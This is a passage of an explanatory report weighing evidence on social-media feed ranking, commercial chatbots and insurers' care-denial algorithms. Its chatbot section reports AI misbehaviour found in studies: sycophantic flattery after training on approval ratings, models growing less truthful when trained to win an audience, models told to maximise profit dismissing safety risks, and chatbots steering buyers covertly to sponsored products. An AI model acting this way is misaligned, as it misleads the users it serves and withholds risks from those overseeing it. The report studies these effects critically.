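| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

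Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100, ranked from least to most conservative, to about 55th. Switching it off moved opinions by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. A small sample does not explain the weaker result, because about three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

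The researchers think whom people follow explains this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27% instead of 22%), fewer by news organisations (11% instead of 27%), and somewhat more conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing if they went back to a chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never switched.

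This would help explain why the Meta experiments found nothing. It also fits an experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Leaving the site removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But only 24% of participants had chosen X's chronological feed, and they may be more easily influenced than others by an algorithm they had avoided. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not adjust for personality. The shift also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

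A shift in political opinion, in either direction, is not in itself a harm. But people of any party should worry that a company can move opinion on a war by adjusting a ranking, which it can do at any time without telling anyone. The experiment also cannot show how much of the shift came from pursuing engagement. X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump in 2024, so some readers will suspect him of arranging it, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company.

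### Must a better feed cost the company money?

If a feed already maximises engagement, any change made for the public's benefit should reduce engagement and therefore revenue. Stray and colleagues tested this more directly than any earlier researchers. Their browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' ordinary rankings or to one of five alternatives, which used language models to identify suitable posts.

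| Alternative ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defied party stereotypes | No clear change |
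| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 by about one place. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

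Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no clear effect elsewhere.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 standard deviations). The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this effect. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

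The polarisation result is fragile. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and none of the rankings had any effect, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome would pass the usual significance test. Agreement with Piccardi's result makes a fluke less likely. The true effect could also be larger than measured, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians and journalists might write differently to suit it, which no experiment on scattered volunteers can detect.

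The experiment's results for X contradict the strong claim that profit requires harm, since several of the alternative rankings kept people on the site longer than X's own feed did. The Facebook results fit the critics' view better, because less divisive feeds reduced use, though only by 22 seconds a day. Time on a site is also only a proxy for profit, and the study did not measure advertising revenue.

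A weaker claim still holds, namely that a company that earns nothing from lower polarisation has little reason to look for rankings that reduce it, even when they would cost it nothing. X could have found these rankings itself, since it had more data and more engineers than a group of academics. The experiment also raises a problem for reformers, because users liked some of the improved feeds less, and a company that ranked purely by satisfaction might have rejected Add News.

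### Teenagers and the evidence from adults

Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect on well-being. But their participants were about 50 years old on average, and Stray and colleagues recruited only adults. The most serious allegations concern children, who were in neither study.

Lerman suggests how a feed might harm a teenager. People pay close attention to those they admire, so pictures of idealised bodies get a lot of engagement, the feed shows more of them, and the viewer compares herself unfavourably with them. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms show more extreme dieting content to users already at risk of eating disorders. She also reports that studies consistently find poorer mental health among people who use digital platforms more. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether the platforms cause it; unhappy teenagers may simply spend more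 time on their phones.

### What the juries decided

The first of thousands of social media addiction lawsuits to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use had contributed to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

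Her lawyers showed the jury Meta's internal documents. One read that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted to increase, but much weaker evidence that Instagram made anyone depressed.

The companies argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. They pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and to K.G.M.'s therapist, who had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. Lerman disputes the assumption behind his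 question, that use reveals what people value.

The jury could accept much of the companies' account and still find against them. It had to decide whether K.G.M.'s compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, though not necessarily the only one, and whether defective design was to blame. The verdict also provides little evidence about ranking, because her lawyers concentrated on features that could exist on a chronological feed, such as autoplay, constant notifications, beauty filters and endless scrolling. They chose this focus because a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their users post.

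In June, the trial judge denied both companies a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). These notices only start the appeals, and the companies will make their arguments in later filings.

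On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under a consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, including the danger to children from sexual predators. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The order also required Meta to make its platforms less addictive and to limit the hours that people under 17 can spend on them (Newsday, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*). Meta said it would appeal.

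Later cases have mostly ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that Meta settled with nearly every state in August for up to $18 billion. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that a second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November when Snap, the last defendant, settled. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because trials are expensive and embarrassing, so settlements are weak evidence about the effects of feeds, though they are relevant to whether liability can restrain firms.

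### One plaintiff and the average user

A verdict about one person cannot measure an average effect. Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram, so the jury had to infer it from her history. Plaintiffs are also far from a random sample of users, since people sue when they believe an app harmed them. The New Mexico case concerned many children, but the jury decided whether Meta had broken the law and did not estimate how much better off they would be with a different product.

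An average can be just as misleading about individuals. Suppose a feed makes 20 of 1,000 teenagers much worse off, by one standard deviation each, and the other 980 slightly better off, by 0.02 standard deviations each. The losses add up to 20 and the gains to 19.6, so a good experiment would probably show no effect on well-being even though 20 teenagers had been badly hurt. The null results from Meta, X and Stray's volunteers are therefore compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, even apart from the difference in age.

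Researchers might settle the question by randomly assigning teenagers to different feeds for a year and measuring the worst outcomes as well as the average. Meta could run this experiment more easily than any university, but its lawyers might advise against it while thousands of lawsuits are pending.

| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic feeds increase use | Strong | Randomised experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X broadly agree |
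| Ranking by engagement favours divisive posts that users don't value | Moderate | An audit of Twitter, and a field experiment on toxic content |
| Switching to a chronological feed changes adults' political views | Strong evidence against, over the periods tested | The Meta and X experiments both found no effect |
| Switching on X's algorithm moved opinion on issues | Moderate | One randomised experiment, in 2023 |
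| Re-ranking can slightly reduce affective polarisation | Moderate | Two experiments found small reductions, but changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had no effect |
| A less divisive feed must reduce use | Moderate evidence against | One experiment, in which use fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X |
| Ranked feeds harm teenagers' mental health on average | Weak | Correlations with overall use, and verdicts that did not measure the effect of ranking |

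## Do chatbots serve users worse when trained for approval or told to make money?

Unlike a feed, which rearranges other people's posts, a chatbot writes an answer for one user, who may have just described her marriage or business plan. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A firm can cause it by accident when it trains a chatbot on users' approval. A firm can also tell a chatbot to make money, and the chatbot's advice may then mainly benefit someone other than the user.

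### How approval ratings produce flattery

Developers usually combine several scores when they train a chatbot, such as how correct and safe its answers are and how much users like them. The chatbot's behaviour therefore depends a lot on how much each score counts.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to spend her savings on opening a restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and has a 90% chance. If approval counts a quarter as much as quality, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.3. The flattering answer can come out ahead even if the model is not reward-seeking.

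Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

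OpenAI is tentative about the cause. The update also changed how the model used recent data and its memory of past chats, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. So the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour.

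The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. But this comparison relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are close to what the company had just trained the model to increase. Learning to win approval at the expense of good advice would therefore improve a model's results on such a test.

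Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even so, the update may have reached many people in those few days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

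Defenders of firms can fairly cite this reversal, since a company that cared only about approval ratings would have kept a model its test users liked. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when user comparisons favour it. But the flattery was obvious, and Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists looking to cover the problem had already contacted him. A model that flattered people a little less might have attracted no journalists and stayed in use.

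### What flattering advice does to people

Milder flattery seems to be common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. All 11 were sycophantic to some degree (Fortune, 2026).

Many of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Other questions described harmful acts, including deceit and crimes, and the models endorsed 47% of these. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to be unemployed for two years in front of his girlfriend. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional",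 seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Replies like this rarely told users outright that they were right, which may be why the flattery was hard to notice.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI about a quarrel, taken from the forum or from their own lives. After a single conversation, those who had used the sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Both groups were equally likely to call their AI objective.

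Here, repeat custom and ratings would both reward the AI that gave worse advice, although repeat custom normally rewards good service. In the study of Claude conversations, users also gave above-average ratings to exchanges that had left them believing something false.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, though, and willingness to apologise is only a proxy for good advice. It is a reasonable one when everyone who read about the quarrel thought the user was wrong, but it is less reliable for participants' own quarrels, because some participants may have been right not to apologise.

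Reducing the flattery may not be technically difficult. Stanford reports that the team could make models less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A firm that made its models less flattering might lose some return visits, so the obstacle could be commercial.

### Models that compete for an audience

OpenAI was training a model to please people in general, whereas sellers and politicians compete to get something more specific from an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined how this competition affects a model's honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

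For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. An audience of 20 invented characters, all played by the older model GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and picked one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the winning versions and to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained model with the model before this training, using new material, and had another AI model, GPT-4o, check each message for claims the source material didn't support.

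| Task and model | Trained version's share of wins | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model called a watch case silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. A trained model also changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 in its text. Campaign statements also became more populist, and social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

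The paper's summary gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, corresponds to an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table, or about three more false posts in every 100. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

It isn't clear that the deception helped the models win. Under a simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its share of wins stayed at almost exactly half. Perhaps training on lively sales copy makes a small model misstate facts more often, whether or not customers reward the misstatements. Training another copy of the model on pitches chosen at random would help separate the two explanations.

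El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more appealing to humans as well as to simulated customers. However, the participants only compared product descriptions. They never received the product, so they could not complain that it was not silicone. The simulation left out returns, bad reviews and consumer law, which discourage lying in a real market.

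### One paragraph about profit

Most businesses will never train a model, but they can still write its instructions. Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tests whether an ordinary business instruction can change a model's advice. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each had to review a document and say whether the board should hear about it.

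The documents were deliberately ambiguous. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. In another, near-misses were several times more frequent on the night shift, which a manager attributed to better reporting. The third was about a cleaning product on the border between two categories of eye irritant.

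The experiment had three versions and ran 3,600 trials in all. In the first version, models saw only the policies of a company called Meridian. The second added a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned against both raising false alarms and missing real risks. The third spelled out the costs of each kind of mistake.

With the profit paragraph, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often, and the share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models nearly always mentioned the risk in their reasoning, but they became more likely to dismiss it on financial grounds. Spelling out the consequences of missing a real hazard reduced the effect only a little.

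The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss the risk and xAI's Grok 3 Mini more than 15, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely shifted. All eight models were small or already superseded when the paper appeared in September 2026. In a preliminary follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank to about 3 points when it used more reasoning effort, which suggests that newer models might shift less. When the danger was clear, as with an immediate fire hazard, every model recommended telling the board, whatever its instructions.

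A further experiment with four of the models varied the wording of the goal.

| Goal in the instructions | Change in how often models dismissed the risk |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 points |
| Pursue profit and safety | +6.4 points |
| Use reasonable diligence | +6.1 points |
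| Pursue safety | +0.6 points |

The paper argues that if the models were merely obeying instructions, they would have become more cautious when told to pursue safety, and they did not. But the company policies shown to every model already required it to report worrying safety trends, so another sentence about safety may have had little effect. The results for "sound business judgement" and "reasonable diligence" are also odd if profit is the cause, because a director might read either phrase as a request for care. Several of the smaller shifts, including the one for "reasonable diligence", could be due to chance.

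It is also uncertain whether the models gave worse advice. A competent reviewer could reasonably go either way on the documents So chose, and the study did not compare the models with human staff who had the same instructions. An employee whose manager talks constantly about profit may also keep quiet about the night shift. But a company that gives the same instructions to the same model at every site would lose the chance that a stubborn safety officer at one of them speaks up.

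### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear only for users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are labelled and kept separate from the answers, which they do not influence. The first rules barred advertisements near topics such as health and politics, and in accounts whose users seemed to be under 18.

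ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, so the company has good reason to want more. The number of advertisers that had used the service rose from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, to over 100,000 by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

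In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or bid for a result such as a purchase. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a separate language model that infers what the user wants from the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. Separating this model from the chatbot is a safeguard because the chatbot's training need not include advertising revenue.

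Other limits have loosened. The first test covered only logged-in adults, but Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that American advertisers can now also reach logged-out users, whose age is presumably harder to guess. In September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). If a sponsored agent talks to the user on an advertiser's behalf, advertisements become much harder to distinguish from answers.

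### What happens when a chatbot does the selling

The best evidence on why that line matters comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 people who regularly read e-books each chose one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing by taste alone would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were considerably more capable than most of those in the profit experiment.

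| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to promote them nearly tripled their sales compared with search. The five models did not differ significantly. Labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, hardly helped. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, and 15% noticed when it had instructions to hide what it was doing.

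The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, and people in every group valued their choices about equally. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between groups. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5% of people switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar. The harm in these experiments was therefore slight, but an unscrupulous firm could promote whatever earned it the most.

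*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who nudged 23 models to favour a sponsored airline. Most of the models recommended its flight even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper itself tests four short requests that users could add to their questions. The best of them cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. However, this only helps users who suspect that a chatbot might be steering them, and most of the book buyers did not.

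As OpenAI describes them, its advertisements are much more like the neutral listing than the sales talk. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a labelled box below an honest answer does users much harm. Users rely for protection on OpenAI's promise that advertising won't influence the answer, and they have little means of checking it. In March OpenAI reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But Salvi's buyers were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, even when the chatbots were steering them, so trust might not fall if the answers got worse. Outsiders could test the promise by asking the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts and comparing the answers.

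### Do paying customers reward accuracy?

Besides advertising, OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, services for businesses, and access to its models for software developers. A defender can argue that all these customers will leave if the answers are bad, so the company has a strong reason to keep its answers accurate. Advertising also helps keep ChatGPT free for people who could not afford a subscription. Free users can turn off the advertisements in return for fewer daily messages.

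This reply is convincing where customers can tell a good answer from a bad one. A software company soon notices when a model's code fails its tests and can switch to a rival. A man who pays every month for advice about his girlfriend can't easily tell whether the advice is good, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest he would prefer the chatbot that flattered him. His subscription gives the firm a reason to satisfy him, which may mean making the chatbot more sycophantic.

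A business customer may also want accuracy for itself and something else for the public. The online shop wants to sell books, and the manufacturer wants fewer costly investigations. Both would complain if the model added up figures wrongly, but the shop has no reason to complain that a reader bought a sponsored novel, and the manufacturer may not learn about a problem on the night shift until someone is hurt. Accuracy for the paying customer therefore protects a user only when she is that customer or when the business would lose something by misleading her.

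| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic | Moderate | OpenAI's account of one update, and consistent findings that users prefer flattering answers |
| Sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a quarrel | Moderate | Three randomised experiments by one team, which measured intentions after a single conversation |
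| Competing for an audience makes models less honest | Weak | Simulated audiences and two small models, with mixed results |
| An instruction to pursue profit makes models play down ambiguous risks | Weak | A simulation with older models, three of which barely shifted |
| A chatbot told to promote products can steer buyers without their noticing | Moderate | Two randomised experiments by one team, with real readers and five more capable models |
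| Advertising has made ChatGPT's answers worse | Argument only | OpenAI denies it, and its figures on trust do not test the answers |
| Subscriptions and business customers keep chatbots accurate | Argument only | Plausible where customers can check the answers |

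## Insurance, prices and work under company algorithms

Unlike a shopper who can avoid a pushy chatbot by buying elsewhere, a patient cannot choose the program that forecasts her nursing-home stay. Tenants and warehouse workers have little more say over the software that helps set their rents and hourly targets.

### How a forecast can shorten a stay

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide public health insurance to older Americans. The government pays these companies mainly a fixed sum per member, which gives them a potential incentive to refuse care, as Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG Report Finds Improper Denials* points out.

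An insurer can refuse to pay for a nursing home at two points. It can deny *prior authorisation*, which the patient needs before she enters, or it can review her stay and stop paying while she is there, as Frances Walter's insurer did. The lawsuit over nH Predict is mostly about stopped payments, whereas the best-known denial statistics are about admissions.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital. naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use the estimates to plan discharges and to help decide when to review each stay. Coordinators can approve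 more days but cannot refuse them. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria and, the company says, do not rely on the program.

Even on this account, the forecast could shorten a stay. Suppose the coordinator schedules a review for day 17 because the program predicted a 17-day stay. If it had predicted 25 days, she might have scheduled the review eight days later. The earlier review could lead a physician to end payment sooner, even if the physician never looked at the forecast.

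### What the lawsuit alleges and where it stands

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its physicians. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports further allegations that plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from nH Predict's forecasts.

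UnitedHealth Group denies most of this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it admits that it did not cover the care Lokken received after the denial, but denies any liability.

In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether the company kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The judge will not rule on whether any patient was entitled to more care. Either side could therefore win without the court establishing how often the nH Predict program was wrong.

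The parties are still gathering evidence. By February 2026 the company had handed over about 5,500 documents, and in March a magistrate judge ordered it to produce many more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer to raise the filed-rate defence, a rule that discourages courts from second-guessing rates a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company was more than a year late in raising it. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. When the company filed its new answer in September, the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other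 members.

### What investigators found about denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, uses figures that insurers supplied to show how often UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied prior authorisation.

| Type of care requested | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
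| Skilled nursing homes | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The company's overall denial rate barely changed, but its denials of nursing home requests rose from 14 per 1,000 in 2019 to 126 per 1,000 in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The investigators found no sign that members' need for nursing home care had fallen.

The company was automating parts of its review process during the same years. Minutes from 2021 record that one model made reviews faster and increased denials, because it led staff to evidence against requests that they had previously missed. The model may have corrected mistakes that had wrongly favoured patients, or it may have looked more for reasons to refuse than for reasons to approve. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. An insurer could use such predictions to fix its mistakes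 early, or to refuse care to people who were unlikely to appeal. The investigators did not establish that the company did either.

The figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the program did not decide admissions and that a naviHealth presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the change of contractor could have contributed to the rise even without the algorithm. Humana, a rival insurer, increased its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. The investigators could not determine whether, or how much, Humana used predictive software for denials.

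Documents from CVS, the third insurer in the investigation, show more about how a firm chooses an objective. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company wanted to deny. In 2022 CVS also lowered the priority of a plan to require fewer authorisations, because the company would have lost too much in savings. The same software could have served patients better or worse, depending on what managers told its designers to maximise.

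*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the federal health department's Office of Inspector General, examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing homes and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%.

naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023, according to the company, so the program probably does not explain that gap. Nor does it explain the much higher rates in Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, which reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict in either setting. If that is true, critics who blame the algorithm may be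 overlooking a more ordinary cause, such as strict human reviewers working for a company that saves money when they refuse.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the nursing-home denials that the inspector general examined. Insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, and 97% of those made by naviHealth. Like the lawsuit's "90% error rate", these reversal rates cover only appealed denials.

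At the inspector general's rates, patients appeal 180 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reverse 171 of those. Nobody has checked the other 820, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17.1%, if all 820 were correct, to 99.1%, if all 820 were mistaken. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range because the patients who appeal are not typical.

Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that insurers reverse a denial only when it was wrong. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, gives another possible reason. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny many requests and reverse its decision when someone appeals. This would explain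 the high reversal rate, but patients who did not appeal could still have been wrongly denied care. Missing paperwork may explain other reversals, since the insurers' trade group AHIP says it explains some denials.

A random sample of denials avoids the problem with reversal rates. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that experts reviewed 250 randomly selected denials from a week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate covers every type of care, so it may be too low for nursing homes, and it predates the rise at UnitedHealth. It still suggests that a reversal rate can be very misleading. A 13% error rate also matters when the errors delay treatment. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days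 on average.

The lawsuit is mainly about payments that stop partway through a stay. The best evidence on these comes from Acentra Health, an independent contractor that hears appeals in 29 states. It sided with patients in 48% of Medicare Advantage cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). That is about half the rate in the lawsuit, though this figure, too, covers only cases that patients chose to appeal.

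According to *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026), Acentra also reported that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice arrived. Both figures could be right, because Medicare pays for a nursing home only if a patient needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient who needs therapy twice a week, for example, does not qualify.

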